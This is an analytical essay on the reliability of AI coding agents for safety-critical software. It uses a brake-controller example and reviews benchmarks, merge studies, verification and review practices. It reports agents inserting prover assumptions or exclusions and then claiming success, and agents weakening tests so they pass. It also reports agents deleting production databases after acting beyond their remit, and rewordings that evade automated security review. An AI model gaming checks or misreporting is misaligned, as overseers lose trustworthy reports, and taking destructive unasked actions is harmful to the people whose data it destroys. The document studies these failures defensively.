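Even a sound test suite covers only part of what a maintainer looks for. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, studied the difference by having four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches as if they were ordinary pull requests (METR, 2026). The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

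Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR counted this rate as a score of 100%, so a model scores 50% if maintainers accept 34% of its patches.

After this correction, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

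They gave several reasons. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which is a nuisance but not necessarily dangerous. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported bug, even though every test had passed. These are the worrying failures for the brake team, and they occurred in mature projects with tests that engineers had screened.

The models were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and no chance to respond to the reviewer, but they also benefited because the maintainers ignored missing tests. METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting could close much of it. The models are also at least a year old, but the warning against reading "80% of tasks passed" as "80% of changes ready to merge" still applies to newer ones.

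Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark around the maintainers' question, with criteria from more than 20 maintainers of 36 repositories. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 came first on the hardest subset with 13.4%. Hyrax's conclusion that 86.6% of AI pull requests fail holds only for this subset, which Cognition chose for its difficulty. In the same month, the same model scored 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro without access to the answers. A score therefore depends at least as much on the tasks and the marking as on the model, and neither score can be used to predict how Opus 4.8 would perform on code for a brake controller.

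### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

Benchmark scores also don't show how success depends on the length of the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on this, proposed a measure that does, called the time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, has the AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon is expected to complete half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent may need only minutes.

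The paper put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. Even the larger set no longer measures the newest models well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

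A 50% success rate is too low to justify letting an agent edit the brake check unsupervised, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also shows an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is more useful here than either figure, because it indicates how quickly the agent becomes more reliable as tasks get smaller.

Two hypothetical agents both have a 50% horizon of ten hours, but agent A has an 80% horizon of two hours and agent B one of five hours. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so cutting the length by a given factor always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. Reaching 99% requires odds of 99:1, which takes 3.3 steps of the same size, because 4 to the power 3.3 is about 99.

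| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Length cut per step | 99% horizon, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 10 hours | 2 hours | 5 times | about 3 minutes |
| **Agent B** | 10 hours | 5 hours | 2 times | about 1 hour |

For work that needs 99% reliability, agent B could take on tasks twenty times as long as agent A could, even though their headline figures are the same.

The values in the last column are calculated, and no one has measured them. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects the horizon at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace to the other two.

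Real projects are also harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when people judge the whole result. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes an expert who is new to the code. A change that takes the brake team's own engineer ten minutes might take such an expert a day, and the longer time is the one to compare with the horizon.

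### What became of agents' code in real projects

Pull requests in working repositories show how the assistants perform on real tasks rather than artificial ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that Codex had by far the highest merge rate, at 90%, but the rates partly reflect where people use each agent. After a statistical adjustment for differences between repositories, Codex's estimated rate drops to 73.5% and Claude Code's is the highest at 84.3%, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. Pull requests written by people had a merge rate of about 85%.

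Reliability also depends on the type of work. Agents did well on typing errors, build scripts and dependency updates, where changes are small and easy to check. They did worse on new functions and on code that evaluates machine-learning models. The last category would include the script from the first section that scores a dangerous-capability test.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also tried to establish which merged changes later caused bugs. They took 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and as many from people, drawn from the same repositories and periods. A program searched for later changes whose descriptions contained words such as "fix" or "crash", then marked the change that had last touched the repaired lines as the source of the bug. In all four periods, the program marked a slightly smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the human ones. The difference was statistically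 significant only in the last period, and it was tiny even then.

This is only weak evidence that agents' code is about as safe as people's, because the tracing method is inaccurate. In an earlier evaluation, the same program found 67% of the changes that had caused bugs, and only 39% of the changes it flagged had caused one. Errors like these make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that 5% of one group's changes and 10% of the other's cause a bug, and that the program finds 67% of those and wrongly flags a further 8% of each group's changes. It would report about 11% and 15%, so the second group would look about a third riskier when it is actually twice as risky.

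Agents also get easier work. Their most common tasks were documentation, dependencies and tests, and the comparison did not match changes by type. Every change in it had already been through whatever review the project required. The result therefore describes agents and maintainers working together, and it does not support dropping review.

Other studies, which Mazloomzadeh and colleagues summarize, fill in some of the picture:

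- Peralta and colleagues read 717 agent pull requests by hand. Only 35.7% of the rejected ones failed because the agent had not done the task correctly, so a low merge rate is not simply an error rate.
- Popescu and colleagues compared about 110,000 pull requests and found that agents' code survives less often than people's and that developers rewrite more of it afterwards.
- Tambon and colleagues sorted 333 bugs in Python code from older models. The two most common kinds were misread requests and missing corner cases, which developers also rated as the hardest to find and fix.

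The overly wide limit in the brake example combines the two.

### Measurements on automotive and embedded code

There is little evidence on safety-relevant code. The most specific measurement comes from *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025), which used PC-lint Plus, a conventional analysis tool, to check C++ written by four chatbots against the MISRA rules for that language. In a follow-up experiment, each chatbot received its own code with the text of a rule it had broken, and had to find and fix every violation.

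One of the three rules forbids silently converting a number between a type that allows negative values and one that doesn't. In a brake controller, such a conversion could turn a wheel-speed difference of −5 into 4,294,967,291. Under the second rule, the programmer must immediately convert the result of a bit operation on small integers back to the original type. Under the third, the programmer must mark as constant any variable that never changes.

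| Chatbot | Sign conversions (5-0-4) | Bit operations (5-0-10) | Constants (7-1-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | fixed all | fixed all | no violations |
| Google Gemini | fixed about half | fixed about half | fixed all |
| Meta AI | found 4 of 21 | fixed all | handled 4 of 7 correctly |
| Microsoft Copilot | no violations | fixed all | fixed 1 of 7 |

Each chatbot worked on different code, so the table isn't a ranking. It shows that in 2025 a model could break a rule and still leave most of the violations in place after it was shown the rule. The models and the 2008 edition of the rules are now out of date. The experiment also used plain chat, whereas a current agent can run the analysis tool itself and try again until the warnings stop.

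A count of MISRA violations is a poor substitute for a fault rate, because code can satisfy every rule and still set a limit that is far too wide.

The other automotive studies, Kirchner and Knoll's on cruise control and the one at AUMOVIO, are about feasibility and acceptance. Neither they nor the larger studies above estimate how often a current agent puts a dangerous fault into a brake controller, a flight computer or an infusion pump. A team that needs this rate has to estimate it from its own work.

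### How many clean runs a low fault rate requires

That number is hard to produce because the faults that matter are rare. The calculation that bounded the brake team's fault rate at 1% after 300 faultless changes works for any number n of faultless changes. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5%, where p is the chance of a fault per change, gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

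| Changes without a fault | Upper bound on the fault rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A team whose assistant makes 100 changes a year would need 300 years to reach the 30,000 changes in the last row. A single fault raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a team that finds one fault in 300 changes can claim only that the fault rate is at most 1.6%.

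Even at a fault rate of 1% per change, a fault becomes likely over many changes. If each change independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that 20 changes are all right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For 100 changes, it is about 37%. If each change had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance for 100 changes would be about 90%.

All of this assumes that the changes are independent, and with a language model they usually aren't. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the same task again therefore adds little information. If a team collects its 300 clean runs by repeating 30 tasks ten times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the task, it has only about 30 independent observations, and its bound rises from 1% to 10%.

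The tasks also have to resemble the work ahead. Imagine that 297 of the team's 300 clean changes touched logging and diagnostics, and three touched the plausibility check. For changes like those three, the exact bound is 63%, so the team would know almost nothing about the assistant's reliability on them. Teams tend to start an assistant on easy jobs, as the agents' pull requests suggest, so a long clean record can be very weak evidence of how it will handle the first difficult one. A team can partly correct for this by taking test tasks from its own history and including more dangerous ones than normally occur.

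Lastly, a change may contain a fault that the team didn't find. If the team's tests catch only half of the faults, 300 changes with no detected fault put an upper bound of 2% on the real fault rate. The incomplete fixes that passed in SWE-bench Pro would all have counted as successes in such a record.

### Outages and lost data

Incident reports describe failures in real use, often ones that no benchmark tests for. On 24 April 2026, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relies on the account of the founder, Jer Crane, who said the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway.

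Kamel (2026) reports in *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to solve the problem itself instead of asking, and ran a destructive command on a resource linked to the live system. The outage lasted about 30 hours. PocketOS recovered a months-old backup and rebuilt other records from payment histories and emails, but it permanently lost more recent data. Crane blamed the infrastructure as well as the agent, because the backups were on the same volumes as the data and Railway's interface didn't require confirmation.

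The agent did this by running a command rather than editing code, so there was no pull request, and the action bypassed the tests and reviewers that a team relies on for code changes. The case supports limiting what an agent's credentials can access, however reliable its code may be.

The headline comes from the "confession" that the model produced when Crane asked for a reason. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, and the log of commands is a better source. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, in the same way as any other text, and it can be plausible but wrong.

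A similar report followed in July, when Antipov (2026) wrote in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and that backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

One well-documented case refutes a claim that something cannot happen. Two accounts involving different models suggest that more than one model can confuse a live system with a test system, so a team shouldn't expect the next update to remove the risk. But the cases don't show how often this happens, or whether agents do it more often than people, who also delete the wrong database. Nobody counts the sessions in which an agent picked the right database, and the press is far more likely to report a dramatic loss than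 a near miss. The public account of the PocketOS case also comes mainly from the company that suffered the loss, which had already contacted lawyers.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages as a result of AI code. That share doesn't give the outage rate per change, because it also depends heavily on how much AI code each organisation uses. If each had merged 1,000 AI-written changes, a 0.16% chance of an outage per change would be enough for 80% of them to have had at least one. If each had merged 10,000, a 0.016% chance would be enough. The same survey result is therefore compatible with assistants whose reliability differs by a factor of ten.

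## Checking each change with tests, proof and review

Nobody has measured how often a current assistant puts a dangerous fault into a brake controller, so the brake team has to check each change. Checks can also miss faults, and the worst checks are those likely to miss the assistant's own mistakes. For example, if the assistant misreads a requirement and writes the test from the same misreading, faulty code can pass the test.

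A check is independent of the assistant if the assistant's mistakes don't carry over into it. It becomes less independent when the assistant writes it, can edit it, or decides whether to run it. The table starts with the checks that depend least on the assistant.

| Check | What goes in | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The source code and fixed rules | Risky constructs, such as a subtraction that can overflow | Clean code that does the wrong thing |
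| Engineers' own tests | The running program, chosen inputs and expected results | Wrong results for those inputs | Situations nobody wrote a test for |
| Proof | The source code and a formal specification | Any input for which the code departs from the specification | Errors in the specification |
| Human review | The changed lines, the requirement and the reviewer's knowledge | A change that solves the wrong problem | Whatever the reviewer skims or doesn't understand |
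| Review by a second model | The changed lines and any text that comes with them | Many ordinary bugs, at little cost | Mistakes that both models tend to make |

### A rule checker outside the agent's control

Static analysis doesn't rely on the language model, but the check still depends on the assistant if the agent chooses when to run it. The AUMOVIO study, *Generation and Verification*, dealt with this by letting developers run the checker themselves on any code, including their own. The agent could still choose among three tools, one that generated functions, one that edited them and the checker, which checked code against a set of rules.

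The checker searches the source code for text patterns. It has 57 coding rules for C and 107 for C++, plus 67 rules on software architecture. AUMOVIO's engineers helped choose the rules, which include testing a pointer before using it. The researchers left out every rule that requires following a value from one function to another, because a pattern search can't do that.

They then compared generated code with AUMOVIO's production code on 822 functions. The best model variant averaged 1.22 coding violations per C function and the engineers 2.45. After inspecting the functions, the researchers concluded that the lower count did not show that the model writes safer code. Generated functions test every pointer within the function. Engineers often leave the test out because the calling function has already made it, but the pattern search can't detect that earlier test and counts a violation.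 The extra tests take up memory and make timing harder to analyse. In C++, where the rules have more to do with the company's own conventions, the engineers averaged 0.84 coding violations and the best variant 1.25. The models had also received the rules in their instructions, so they could score well by producing the patterns the checker looks for, whether or not the code became safer.

Nine developers used the assistant on their own tasks for two weeks. The checker ranked as the most-used tool with only four mentions, against three for each of the other two tools, and the researchers kept no usage logs. They also didn't compile or test the generated functions, so nobody knows how many real faults the checker caught. A check that runs without waiting for the agent is still worth copying. A team can go further by running the analysis on the server for every pull request, where neither the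 agent nor a hurried engineer can skip it.

### Tests the assistant cannot edit

A test is only as good as the source of its expected results. When an assistant writes tests for existing code, it usually reads the code first and may treat what the code does as correct. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite research by Huang and colleagues in which model-written tests were substantially less accurate and found fewer bugs when the prompt contained incorrect code.

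In the brake example, the assistant might widen the limit everywhere and add a test that requires the warning lamp to stay off when a sensor reads 20 km/h too low on a straight road. The test would pass and raise the coverage figure, even though it treats the faulty behaviour as correct. Such tests record what the code does now, so they can reveal later changes in behaviour, but they are not evidence that the original behaviour was right.

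An agent that has to make all tests pass can do so by weakening one. The server rule from the tool classification example, which blocks edits to existing tests until a second engineer approves them, prevents the simplest version of this. The rule also has to cover the files that determine which tests run, and the helper functions and recorded sensor data that the tests use. Otherwise the agent could disable a test without editing it. The team can also keep some tests in a repository the assistant can't read, so the assistant can't fit its code to them. This protection adds work, because an engineer has to update the tests whenever a requirement changes.

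Protected tests may still be too weak. Mutation testing measures their strength by planting small errors in the code and counting how many the tests detect. Suppose the controller should signal a fault when one wheel's speed differs from the others by more than 15 km/h on a straight road. The team has two tests, with differences of 5 and 40 km/h, and later adds two more.

| Planted fault | Tests at 5 and 40 km/h | Tests at 5, 15, 16 and 40 km/h |
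|---|---|---|
| The code never signals a fault | Detected | Detected |
| "More than 15" becomes "less than 15" | Detected | Detected |
| "More than 15" becomes "15 or more" | Missed | Detected |
| The limit becomes 30 km/h | Missed | Detected |

The first two tests run every line of this check, so a coverage report would show 100%, yet they detect only half of the planted faults. On real code, a tool can plant hundreds of faults automatically. Some never change the program's behaviour, and someone has to identify those by hand.

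Mutation testing would expose the temperature test that Seres described, which compares a function with itself and so passes whatever fault the tool plants. But it would not show that a test expects the wrong value. If the code and the tests both used a limit of 25 km/h instead of 15, the tests could detect every planted fault and still pass code that has the wrong limit.

### Proof against a specification

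Four wheel speeds with 3,000 possible values each give 81 trillion combinations, even before counting how the speeds change over time. That is too many for any test suite to try, but a proof can cover them all.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), by an employee of the German IT security company secunet, describes how AI agents wrote security software and a separate program checked the proofs. The agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for mathematical analysis. A tool called GNATprove turns the code and its specification into proof obligations, which are statements that must hold if the code meets the specification. For example, one obligation might be that an index into a list of four wheels always lies between 1 and 4. Automatic solvers try to prove each obligation. If the solvers fail, the agent gets an error message, often with a counterexample,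 and tries again.

Philipp gave directions and reviewed results but wrote no code or proofs for the agents. Partway through, he switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and saw no change in quality. He credits the steady quality to the prover, which stayed the same.

The collection has about 78,000 lines of code. Agents wrote nearly all of it, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. For the SHA hash functions, AES encryption and the X25519 key exchange, the proofs show that the code computes what a mathematical model specifies. For the network protocols and the encryption schemes that are meant to withstand quantum computers, they show only that the code has no run-time errors, such as an overflow or an out-of-bounds access. Such code can still compute the wrong result, and none of the protocols has a proof of security.

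Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate comes from one module, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write comparable code and prove it free of run-time errors. Supervising the agents took about six hours, a ratio of 40. Including the time for review and for preparing the agents' instructions lowers the ratio to about 20, which corresponds to 12 hours.

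Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative. An experienced developer might have needed less time than the junior one, and the ratio doesn't cover the harder job of proving that a program computes the right result. But even a fivefold saving in time could make proof practical for modules that teams now only test.

A proof can miss an error that the specification doesn't rule out. In FrodoKEM, the agent's encoding routine always used two bits per number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof obligation held, and the official test values for the smallest version matched. Only the test values for the larger versions revealed the mistake.

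In its implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. The proofs still succeeded because no proof obligation covered the order of the fields. The fault appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

For the brakes, a proof could show that the controller signals a fault whenever the wheel speeds differ by more than the limit for the current steering angle. If the assistant had put its own limits into the specification, the proof would succeed with almost any limits, so someone who knows the brakes has to read the specification. Recordings of real drives with faulty sensors could serve the same purpose as OpenSSH, because they don't come from the assistant.

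The agents also bypassed the prover. When one could not prove some obligations, it inserted statements that made GNATprove assume them, then reported success. Philipp found this in review and forbade it. Later the agent excluded parts of the code from the analysis, which has much the same effect. He couldn't ban exclusions altogether because some code, such as the network connection handling, needs them. A team could have the server list every new assumption or exclusion in a pull request and require an engineer's approval.

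A proof about source code also does not cover compiler errors. In this project, it does not cover how long the program takes to run either, which matters because a brake controller that computes the right answer too late is dangerous.

### Human review when output doubles

A reviewer can notice things that no rule, test or specification covers, for example that a complaint about bends is no reason to change the limit on straight roads. But reviewing takes time, and assistants increase the amount of code to review.

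He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Review changed as follows:

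| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Combined with the growth in volume, this means the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

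The merge rate barely changed, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He et al. claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality, not that the lighter review still caught the defects.

A defect shows up in the revert figures only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of repairing it. Suppose 2% of merged changes contain a defect and the team reverts a quarter of those, giving a revert rate of 0.5%. If the share with a defect doubles to 4% but the team reverts only an eighth of those, the rate is still 0.5%. The team could revert a smaller fraction if fewer people know the code well enough to trace a failure, or if asking the assistant for a repair becomes easier than undoing the change. The number of reverts per developer did rise, by an estimated factor of 1.4, but the revert rate stayed low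 because the total number of pull requests rose faster.

Revert rates are even less informative for safety-relevant code, where a fault can go years without causing a failure. A limit that is too wide in the plausibility check, for example, does no harm until a wheel sensor fails.

Open-source projects show a similar thinning of review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied over 2,000 repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Among pull requests without detectable AI use, about 80% had a human review in both early 2024 and 2026. But by June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for these pull requests and to 36% for those with detectable AI use. Part of the decline may come from changes that contain more routine code.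 It is also consistent with reviewers reading less closely, which the share of reviewed pull requests would not show.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at open-source pull requests people made with AI help. Of the merged requests, 79% had received no review or comment from anyone except their creator.

The evidence on how quickly AI-written pull requests merge is mixed. At the company He and colleagues studied, they took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' pull requests in open-source projects merged faster than people's. They suggest that the agents' changes may be smaller and more focused, but a fast merge can also mean that nobody reviewed the change closely.

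### Whether people understand the code they approve

Even a reviewer with enough time may not understand the code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(Im)Paired Programming* with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, showed each change for approval and summarized its work. The other group used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

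Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add features without the agent. The agent group had done better on the original task but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. It did only slightly better on the additional features. Among students who had done equally well on the first task, those from the chatbot group did better at adding features.

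Some of the lower scores matter less to a brake team than others, because some questions asked which functions the code contained, and a reviewer can look that up. The gap did not hold for questions about what would happen if a certain line changed, and predicting this is the skill a reviewer needs most. The model was the older GPT-4.1, and the participants were students who had not been told to expect questions. Professionals who know they will have to answer for the code may read it more carefully.

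In the study, students who pasted in the task description or automatically accepted the agent's edits tended to understand less, and those with stronger programming skills understood more. With the agent's help, however, weaker students produced code about as accurate as that of stronger ones on the first task. A team that judges reviewers by how much working code they deliver could therefore assign the wrong people to review the brake check.

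### What a second model adds

When people can't keep up, another model can review the code. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same defects. Suppose a change history contains 1,000 defects and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them.

| Defects | Independent reviewers | Reviewers with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The first reviewer misses | 100 | 100 |
| The second misses, out of those 100 | 10 | 50 |
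| The second misses, out of the other 900 | 90 | 50 |
| The second misses in total | 100 | 100 |
| Both miss | 10, or 1% | 50, or 5% |

Each reviewer misses 10% of defects in both columns, but five times as many defects get past both when they share errors. Testing the reviewers separately would not reveal the difference. The team would have to give both of them the same known defects, for example from its own history, and count how many both miss.

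*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the model writing code and the model reviewing it are likely to share errors when they come from the same family, because they have similar training. It adds that a reviewer without an outside specification can only compare the code with itself. The claim about shared errors is a hypothesis for code review, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence from multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or used the same base architecture, and also if both were more accurate overall.

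A reviewer from another developer is therefore the better choice, though it may still share some errors with the assistant. More accurate models can still be better reviewers, even if they share a larger proportion of their misses. If two models each miss 10% of defects and share half of those misses, 5% of defects get past both. If two better models each miss 4% and share three-quarters of those misses, only 3% get past both.

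Model reviewers also reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave five models correct and faulty programs and asked whether each program met its requirements. When the models rejected correct code, they usually described a plausible fault that didn't exist, most often a logic error.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones because most changes are fine. If 20 out of 1,000 changes have a defect, a reviewer that flags 90% of those and 10% of the good changes raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Developers who find that about five out of six alarms are false may stop reading them.

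The Linux kernel project runs several leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). If a finding counts only when the models agree, the filter also drops real findings. Two independent models that each find 90% of defects would both find only 81%. For safety-relevant code, it is safer for a person to check anything that either model flags.

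*Generation and Verification* cites a study by Mitropoulos and colleagues, who found that the way a change is described also sways automated security reviews. They repeatedly reworded the description of a change, testing it against their own copy of the review system, and got past the review in every case they tried. A coding assistant often describes its own change, so the reviewing model should get the original requirement and the changed lines without that description. An update can weaken the reviewing model as well as the assistant.

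### When the supervising software failed

Ferris and Bonilla studied a case in which almost everything described above came from AI. A woman without formal software training ran a healthcare practice's platform for scheduling, payroll and note-taking, which Claude had written. A separate Claude session reviewed each change without seeing the conversation that produced it. Other sessions audited the whole system from time to time, and she asked models from several companies for advice on difficult decisions. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and checked her account against six months of project records.

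Because she could not review the code, she approved the plan before the agent started and tried the result on a private test copy. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to its data. She also decided which lessons the agents could save for later sessions. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said, and the project checked its tests by recreating the original failures to see whether the tests would catch them.

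This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved properly. The clearest failures occurred where she depended on software to tell her what was happening:

- Several backup monitors checked that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting an error.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 10 out of 100 checks crash, 88 pass and 2 fail, such a report shows 98% instead of 88%.
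- A monitor mistook a long-running job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

Each of these has a remedy. A backup check can restore the backup and open a file. A report can list the checks it expected and count any missing result as a failure. A monitor can raise an alarm and leave the repair to a person.

These failures concern monitors, audits and automatic repairs. Ferris and Bonilla don't count the defects that the reviewing sessions missed, but they warn that the reviewers came from the same model family as the builder and may have shared its blind spots. They also compared the project's checks with established lists of security concerns and found a check for 69 of 84 items, which shows broad coverage but not that the checks worked. The case covers one platform and one operator, who also designed the process, so it can't show that this approach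 is safe enough for anything else.

### Sign-off, disclosure and bans

A team also needs rules about who answers for a change. The Linux kernel has some of the most detailed public ones. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line that every contribution needs. A person must add it, after reviewing all the AI-generated code, and take full responsibility for the contribution. The line certifies that the contributor has the legal right to submit the code, so it doesn't prove that anyone read it. But accountability may improve checking. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

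The documentation also says that for any non-trivial bug, an assistant must try to write a program that reproduces the failure, then use it to verify the fix. If the assistant can't reproduce the bug or test the fix, it must say so. The documentation recommends writing the fix in the session that found the bug, because the model still has the relevant context. But that context could also include a misunderstanding that affects the fix. The test program gives some protection against this, provided a person confirms that it shows the reported problem.

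For less than a year, the Linux kernel documentation asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line with the name of the AI tool and the model version. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, put forward a change by Christian Brauner that replaced both with the word "LLM". Brauner argued that naming models gave companies free advertising and added little useful information.

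In October, the kernel's leading maintainers agreed to drop the line, as Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports. Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle carried it, and one maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors use language models. The documentation no longer mentions the line.

The line helped little in judging a single patch, since the code needs the same review either way. A record of model versions is more useful when someone later discovers that a particular version made a certain kind of mistake, because the team can then find the other changes that version produced. The kernel project could not make thousands of contributors keep such a record, but a company can have its own software log the version automatically, and the brake team has good reason to do so.

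Some projects ban AI-written code. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) lists the operating system NetBSD among them, while the graphics project Mesa requires contributors to understand any generated code they submit. The Russian-language news report *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026) reports that the computer maker System76 bans AI content from its COSMIC desktop.

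Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, rejects such bans. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports his view that contributors should understand their code, whatever tools they use. A ban is also hard to enforce, because a contributor can paste in AI-written code without saying so. A company can more easily enforce a narrower rule, such as the server rule that protects the brake directory, although an engineer could still copy the assistant's code into that directory by hand.

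Applying Torvalds' standard requires a way to check whether people understand their code. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, at short notice and for perhaps 90 minutes. The people being questioned may use AI to find and display the code, but not to answer. If nobody can explain an important part, any release that depends on the work has to wait. No AI developer has tried this yet.

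The audits would cover only a sample of the work. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one that would. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Sampling suits a large laboratory that wants to notice a general decline in understanding. The plausibility check is a small piece of code that rarely changes, so the brake team could ask an engineer to explain every change to it before the merge, including why the new limit is safe on a straight road.

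## When AI developers let a model edit the code that tests it

At an AI developer, a coding assistant may edit the code used to test whether its own model is safe to release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. The company warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the system that measures it. It added that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

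OpenAI made a similar disclosure the same month. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said its team had used early versions of the model to debug the model's own training and diagnose test results.

At least one of Anthropic's decisions about Opus 4.6 was close. The company had to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, an ability that would call for further safeguards. Anthropic could have ruled this out if the model had scored below certain thresholds on benchmark tasks, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. Scoring scripts don't produce such judgements, but the scores people have seen may influence them.

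### How much code the models write

The available figures on how much code AI writes come from the companies themselves. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that entered Anthropic's production codebase in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company's leadership puts the share above 90% including scripts and experimental code. That higher figure may be more accurate for evaluation code, much of which consists of scripts. An older figure comes from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed.

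According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight, in 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development in August 2026. The share was below 1% in February.

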